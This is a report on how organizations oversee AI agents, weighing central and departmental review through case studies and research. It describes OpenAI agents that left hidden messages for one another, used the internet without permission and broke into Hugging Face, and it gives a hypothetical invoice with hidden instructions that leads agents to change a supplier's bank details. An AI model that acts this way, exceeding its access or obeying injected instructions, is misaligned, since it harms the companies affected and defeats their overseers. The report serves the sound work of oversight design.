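Anthropic had a longer episode that summer, when three separate faults in its computer systems made some of Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. Users complained, but Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The company wrote in a review, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, that its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test of only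 the final result may miss it.

According to Anthropic's review, the first fault sent requests to the wrong servers and initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. That is forty times the rate of the fault in the hypothetical company. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have contained about eight affected ones. But Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported, so the users were the only people who routinely saw the bad answers.

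Their first complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic Postmortem*. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another, according to a summary of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change it had made that day to how it distributed requests among servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

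In 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and again described very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes had each affected a different group of users on a different schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had fixed all three by April 20.

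In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed that something was wrong, but only the company's engineers could find out what. A user who gets a bad answer can't see which server produced it or what the company recently changed. Somebody has to compare the complaints with recent changes, and a central team is well placed to do that if it reads the complaints. These accounts come from the companies and describe faults that users eventually exposed. Faults that neither users nor engineers noticed don't appear in such reviews, so the cases can't show what share of problems users catch.

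### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a less favourable example for frontline oversight. People and software at two companies noticed different parts of it over about eight weeks. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
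| Late May | A team inside OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and saw agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the messages or their importance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security software raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
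| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to it | They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion | It removed the intruder and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible |
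| July 19 | OpenAI's security software raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day they linked the activity to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems several days before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a worried customer. On July 20 the two companies compared their findings and discovered that they had been examining the same stolen passwords. But OpenAI staff had seen the agents misbehaving in May, more than six weeks before the attack.

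Specialists and their software made most of the discoveries. An OpenAI team saw the first signs in May, and there is no evidence that ordinary users of either company's products noticed anything. This isn't surprising, since the agents were working in an internal test that no customer could see. Hugging Face's specialists also fell short. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that Hugging Face's defences had blocked many attempted attacks over several days and nobody had responded. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

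OpenAI's larger failure was that it didn't properly pass on or act on what its staff had seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident didn't appreciate what the internal team had observed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In August OpenAI was still reviewing how this had happened.

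OpenAI's remedy is to centralize its response to incidents. It plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop a test. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The June 27 alert might have ended differently under that rule, although the staff had understood part of what was happening and still thought it safe to continue. Better central coordination would have helped most with the May observation, which somebody already knew about.

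OpenAI also says that its newer software for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The case is good evidence against leaving each team to judge on its own what it sees, but it also shows that the first people to see a problem may work outside the team responsible for security incidents.

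### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years, and few of the people who enforced the company's rules could read it. Steve Stecklow of Reuters wrote in *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018) that in early 2015 only two people reviewing reported posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Facebook had no staff in the country. When Reuters put a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims through Facebook's translation tool, the tool produced a harmless-looking English sentence about a rainbow.

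In September 2017, six Myanmar organizations found messages spreading through Facebook's Messenger service that warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Messenger had no button in Myanmar for reporting them. By the time the organizations emailed people they knew at Facebook, the messages had been circulating for three days. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later gave this as an example of the company's systems detecting a problem. The organizations replied in an open letter in April 2018: "We believe your system, in this case, was us". Zuckerberg apologized for not having made their role clear.

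Facebook had a great deal of data about these messages, but its staff apparently didn't recognize the pattern. The groups could read the messages and knew how dangerous they were. But they had no formal way to raise the alarm and depended on personal contacts, so anyone without a contact at the company would have had little chance of being heard.

Facebook then hired about 100 Burmese speakers to review posts. In late 2017, it found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before a user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, it found 63%. Better software accounts for part of the rise, and the figures don't show how much hate speech remained on the site. Still, the rise suggests that a central operation can correct this kind of weakness by hiring people with the missing knowledge, as long as it discovers that the knowledge is missing. In Myanmar, Facebook was slow to act even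 though local groups had warned it for years.

### People who defer to the AI

Staff who work closely with an AI system may still miss its mistakes. In the hospital example at the start, a radiologist protects a patient by noticing a bleed that the AI tool has missed. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists resist wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

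| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the supposed AI was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Some of the difference could come from the mammograms themselves, if the 12 with wrong suggestions happened to be harder to read. The radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, so they may have taken less care, or more care, than they would with a real patient.

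People also miss problems when the software doesn't alert them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on their instruments. Some also had an automated aid that usually pointed these events out. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid, even though the instruments showed the event clearly to both groups. The participants weren't trained pilots, but the result is worrying for any department whose staff rely on an agent to tell them when something is wrong.

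McNamara, a nurse practitioner who also hunts for intruders on US Army networks, writes in *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* that care teams can get so used to an AI tool that "the recommendation becomes the decision". McNamara has also seen tired security analysts stop scrutinizing alerts. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that moving the work to a central team wouldn't remove the problem.

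The frontline can lose most of its advantage in the sampling example if staff defer to the agent. Suppose the 20 affected people are now the company's own staff, and each one's 5% chance of reporting the fault comes from a 25% chance of noticing it and a 20% chance of then telling somebody. If staff trust the agent so much that each has only a 5% chance of noticing, each one's chance of reporting the fault falls to 1%, and the company's chance of hearing about it that day falls from 64% to 18%. Having staff decide the refund themselves in at least a few cases a day, before they see the agent's answer, would help more than a reporting button, which doesn't help people who haven't noticed anything.

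## Arrangements that combine central and local oversight

A central team often lacks local knowledge, while reviewers scattered among departments are easily overloaded and see only part of a problem. Many organizations will therefore want both central and local oversight. Combining them is difficult, as the American sociologist Charles Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*. After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded that some technologies need central control and local discretion at the same time, and that an organization may be unable to provide both.

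### Perrow's dilemma

In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, so a failure in one part soon spreads to others. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach an absent professor's class and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision.

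Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But when failures interact unexpectedly, the operators closest to the equipment need discretion, because only they can work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. The staff could easily have handled any of them alone, but together they produced misleading readings, and operators who followed their training made things worse. More than half of the reactor's core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

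Perrow found that organizations with risky systems tended to centralize too much, because designers and managers like to keep control. But fast central responses had advantages, and Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign the technology, which would make it much less efficient.

The hypothetical company has a milder version of this problem. Its payroll agent can pay everyone within minutes. Its agents also use one another's output, so a mistake in purchasing may first appear as a strange refund in customer service. The company could ease the dilemma by slowing some things down. For example, holding every large payment for an hour before sending it to the bank would give purchasing staff and central reviewers time to talk. According to Perrow, air traffic control became less tightly coupled in a similar way once rules on keeping aircraft apart became practical.

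### Aircraft carriers and their critics

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that some organizations are both centralized and decentralized. They called these high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work for long periods with very few disasters.

*Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships with a steep hierarchy on paper. But things can happen too fast on the flight deck for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranked sailor there has the authority and the duty to suspend operations. A sailor who does this by mistake may face criticism but no penalty, and one who was right often gets public praise. In an emergency, authority moves to whoever has the relevant information and training, whatever their rank.

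The crew also check each other constantly. Before each landing, sailors set the four machines that catch the plane for its weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. By April 1987, planes had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which required about a million settings. There was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that these organizations never faced Perrow's dilemma, because their work was loosely coupled and well understood. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Its sailors can decide only to abort a landing, and the conditions for doing so are fairly simple.

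For harder decisions, Dulac and colleagues point to the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable didn't know how their decisions would combine. More local discretion wouldn't have helped, because each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it.

Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units in the original research weren't necessarily representative of their organizations. Sagan, who questioned the value of extra guards, also tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, reports that the high-reliability theory did worse in that test.

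Even good routines can lapse. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, recounts how the American submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001, partly because a sonar operator and another technician didn't question their commander's actions even though their job descriptions required them to.

People understand AI agents much less well than they understand the arresting gear that catches aircraft on a carrier, so the carrier research gives little support for letting departments make every decision about their agents. It gives stronger support for letting local staff make the one simple, urgent decision to stop an agent.

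### Trained staff in each department

In one arrangement, a central team writes the rules, trains one or two people in each department and handles the cases that need rare skills. The trained staff keep their ordinary jobs but also deal with questions that depend on local knowledge. This mainly reduces the loss of frontline knowledge. It also takes some work off the central team, and if one department's agent produces a flood of alerts, someone in that department can help.

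Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that public bodies will need an arrangement of this kind for AI agents. They interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how their agencies supervise digital projects. Separate units were responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. But project teams consulted these units only at particular moments, such as the launch of a new feature, and supervision largely ended once the units had given their approval.

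Agents act far too often for a department to consult a separate unit about each event. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments using agents to do much of the oversight, with central coordination. They would also keep some central oversight, partly because an agent may influence the judgment of the staff who work with it.

The interviews also showed that a powerful central unit can have drawbacks. Its relations with project teams were often adversarial, and some officials had censored themselves or scaled back projects before involving it. A department that expects a veto may tell its overseers as little as possible. Officials who had worked in teams that mixed supervisors and project staff reported more success.

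The main drawback is the staff time required. The officials said that colleagues outside digital units often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues suggest giving these staff controls that use the language of their own jobs instead of technical measurements.

The evidence for this arrangement is thin. All six officials came from a course that Schmitz coordinated, and they described how their agencies handled existing projects. Nobody measured whether departments with trained staff catch more of their agents' mistakes.

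### Three lines

The three lines model, which banks and many other companies use to manage risk, divides the work among three groups. Operating staff provide the product or service and manage the risks that come with it. Risk specialists advise them and monitor and challenge their work. Internal auditors, who don't answer to management, check the work of both groups and report to the board.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies. The people who lead research projects or develop products would form the first line. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff would form the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett advises large technology companies to have their existing risk and audit teams cover AI, because a new AI risk team could make it unclear who is responsible. Smaller laboratories usually had no internal auditors in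 2022 and would have to appoint some.

In the hypothetical company, the departments would be the first line and the central team the second. But Schuett puts a compliance team in the second line only if it supports others and has no power to decide. A central team that clears alerts and stops agents does some of the first line's work, so it can't judge that work independently, which makes internal audit more important.

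The model mainly reduces the risk of capture and of dishonest overseers, because the auditors can report directly to the board. It can also expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. However, it requires extra staff and slows decisions. Critics argue that operating staff have reasons to put profit first, that risk specialists may know too little to challenge them, and that specialists may not realize they see only what operating staff choose to show them. The three groups can also create a false sense of security, since each may rely on the others.

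The model is very popular. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence suggests that internal audit alone does. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. But this finding is about managers' perceptions, and the units could have differed in other ways.

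### Many people who can stop, few who can restart

The aircraft carrier's rule is easy to adapt to AI agents. Anyone who works with an agent could pause it without permission, but only a few people could restart it, switch off its alerts or give it new powers. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied describe almost the reverse, naming someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it.

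This arrangement prevents one absent or mistaken person from keeping a faulty agent running. It also saves time. Suppose an agent is making one wrong payment a minute. If a clerk has to alert the central team, the alert waits about 3 minutes and the check takes another 10, so the agent makes about 13 more wrong payments before anyone stops it.

The drawback is unnecessary stops. Suppose a company has ten agents, which together work about 20,000 hours a year counting only office hours, and 200 staff who can each pause an agent. If each person does so needlessly once a year and an agent takes an hour to restart, the company loses 200 hours of agents' work, or 1%. If restarting takes half a day, the loss is 4%, and managers will start to discourage people from pausing agents. The people who can restart agents therefore have to be available quickly.

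Stopping an agent isn't always safe. If someone pauses it halfway through payroll, half the staff don't get paid, and a careless restart could pay the other half twice. Each department should decide in advance where its agent can safely stop. A pause that lets the current payment finish but blocks the next one will often be enough.

The evidence comes mostly from work such as carrier landings, where stopping is simple and usually safe. It also suggests that a formal right to stop isn't enough. Sailors on the flight deck knew they wouldn't be penalized for an honest mistake, while the technicians on the *Greeneville* had a duty to speak up but stayed silent. A company could practise stops when nothing is wrong, and thank people who stop an agent for a sensible reason that turns out to be wrong.

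### Two-person approval and institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the idea that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and that an organization should plan for this. Laux takes this approach from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections, courts and a free press all assume that officials may fail them. Laux derives six principles for human oversight, mainly for public bodies:

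- **Justification:** the organization shows that its overseers are competent and, ideally, tests how well they do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** overseers, especially outside auditors, don't keep the same assignment forever.
- **Collective decisions:** important decisions need more than one person.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no overseer has every power, and overseers check one another.
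- **Justiciability and accountability:** people whom the AI system harms can challenge what happened.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how the oversight works.

The principles sometimes conflict. For example, replacing auditors regularly makes it harder for a company to win them over, but each new auditor has to learn how the system works. Laux argues from theory and doesn't measure how much harm the principles prevent.

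Two-person approval makes decisions collective, which greatly reduces the insider risk from a small central team as long as a corrupt reviewer can't easily find an accomplice. Its effect on honest mistakes depends on which decisions require both people to agree. Suppose a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a wanted person, and each human checker independently misjudges 20% of wrong matches and 20% of correct ones.

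| Who must confirm the match | Wrong matches confirmed | Correct matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two people | 4% | 36% |
| At least two of three people | 10% | 10% |

Requiring two people to agree protects innocent passers-by but misses more of the people the police are looking for. That is reasonable if a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed match. If the aim is to get more decisions right overall, adding a third person helps more, and Laux makes the same point about groups of two. The figures also depend on the checkers making errors independently, and a second checker with the same training and blind spots would add much less protection.

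Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes a two-person rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from features such as their faces. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Those are some of the main uses of such systems, so the exception could be large.

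The rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for this category of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same new date.

For other AI systems, an organization has to decide for itself which actions are serious enough to justify a second person's time. It could also hide each person's verdict from the other until both have decided, so neither can go along with the other.

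### Outside audits and protected reporting

An outside auditor doesn't depend on the company's leaders for promotion, and may notice something that everyone inside has stopped questioning. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again, so Laux suggests rotating auditors. Schuett adds that outside auditors often lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that an audit usually covers only one moment. Schuett therefore recommends using outside auditors alongside internal ones.

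Employees can fill some of these gaps if they can report problems without losing their jobs. If auditors visit once a year, a fault that begins at a random time continues for six months on average before the next visit, while an employee might report it the same day. Auditors who receive such reports also know where to look. Together, audits and protected reporting mainly reduce capture, and they can help with shared blind spots if the auditor has a different background from the company's staff.

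The drawbacks include the auditor's fee, staff time and the risk of leaks. A company could reduce that risk by writing down what employees may tell an auditor and through which channel. Written rules would also make it easier to settle disputes such as the one over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed.

Three American states have laws on these matters for large developers of the most advanced AI models:

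| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

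The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in New York and California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits required in Illinois. Illinois is the first state to require them, so evidence on whether they work is at least a year away.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and must update them monthly on the report's status. This limit matters for distributed oversight because an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

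None of the three state laws specifies whether a developer should centralize its oversight. They also wouldn't apply to the hypothetical company, which uses AI agents but doesn't develop advanced models. It would have to set up its own audits and protect its own staff.

### The company redesigned

Suppose the company keeps its ten reviewers but puts nine in a central team with a shared queue and moves the tenth to internal audit, reporting to the board. Each department also trains two of its existing staff to settle routine alerts that depend on local knowledge, such as whether an order for 400 chairs was a mistake.

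The nine reviewers on the central team can clear 54 alerts an hour. If the trained staff settle one alert in ten, 45 of the usual 50 reach the central team. If the team also gets one request an hour to approve a restart or a similar action, it has 46 checks an hour. The average wait is then about 4 minutes, close to the 3 minutes for the original pool of ten.

At 10 minutes per alert, the trained staff in each department spend about 40 minutes a day on alerts. Across ten departments, that comes to 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, nearly another full-time job. If the departments stop doing this work, the central team will have 51 checks an hour, and the average wait for a check will rise to about 16 minutes.

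Gaube and colleagues expect people at several levels to take part in oversight, but they want organizations to give each of them explicit tasks.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Software raises alerts. Staff and customers can report anything odd. The auditor rechecks 5 settled alerts an hour and one action that raised no alert. |
| Escalating | Every report goes to the central queue and to the department's trained staff. Reports about the central team go to the auditor. A named person replies to each one. |
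| Deciding | Trained staff decide routine cases below a set value. The central team decides expensive or unusual cases and any that involve several departments. Leaders can overrule a decision only in writing. |
| Intervening | Anyone in a department can pause its agent, and any central reviewer can pause any agent. A restart needs one trained person from the department and one central reviewer. |

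An outside auditor examines the whole arrangement once a year and can speak to staff without their managers present.

Suppose the purchasing agent changes the bank details of a supplier that has used the same bank for years. A purchasing clerk thinks this is strange, pauses the agent and reports the change. A central reviewer sees that another department's agent made the same kind of change an hour earlier and pauses that agent too. Purchasing phones the supplier, which knows nothing about a new bank. The central team then finds hidden instructions in an invoice that both agents had read. Neither the clerk nor the reviewer could have worked this out alone.

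The next table compares the five arrangements by the failures they address. The ratings are judgements, because nobody appears to have tested the arrangements against each other.

| Arrangement | Too many alerts | One bad or late decision | Insider threat | Capture | Shared blind spots | Lost local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in departments | Helps | Helps a little | Slightly worse | Helps a little | Helps if training differs | Helps a lot |
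| Three lines | Little effect | Helps later | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Many can stop, few can restart | Worse if stops are frequent | Helps a lot | Helps with restarts | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Two-person approval | Worse | Fewer wrong approvals, more delay | Helps a lot | Little effect | Little effect if training is alike | Helps if one person is local |
| Outside audit and protected reporting | Little effect | Usually too late | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps if auditors differ | Helps if staff report |

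Trained staff slightly increase the insider threat because more people can clear alerts. Two-person approval gives little protection against capture when both people answer to the same boss. In the redesigned company, a restart requires approval from people in two different reporting lines, which helps unless the chief executive pressures both.

### A failure that the redesign permits

Suppose the purchasing agent has permission to choose cheaper shipping and finds a slower carrier that saves $4 per order. The customer service agent has permission to refund $50 when a delivery is late. The company sends 1,000 orders a day, and the slower carrier delivers 200 of them late. The company saves $4,000 on shipping and pays $10,000 in refunds, so it loses $6,000 a day.

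No alert goes off, because both agents stay within their limits. Purchasing staff see a saving and have no reason to press the stop button. Customer service staff see correct refunds for late deliveries, and most customers are satisfied with $50. The auditor examines single actions from either department and finds each one correct. The company might not notice the loss until someone in finance adds up the month's refunds. If it sold medicines, some patients would meanwhile be going without them, which a refund wouldn't fix.

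Dulac and colleagues describe this kind of problem in the Zeebrugge disaster, where decisions that seemed reasonable separately were dangerous together. The central team could look for such combinations in advance, but ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each agent can take many different actions.

The company can limit the damage without predicting the cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way it might sink. A daily limit of $2,000 on refunds for late deliveries would pause the refunds after the 40th, and somebody would have to find out why so many orders were late. But the company would have to choose which totals to limit before it knew which ones would matter.
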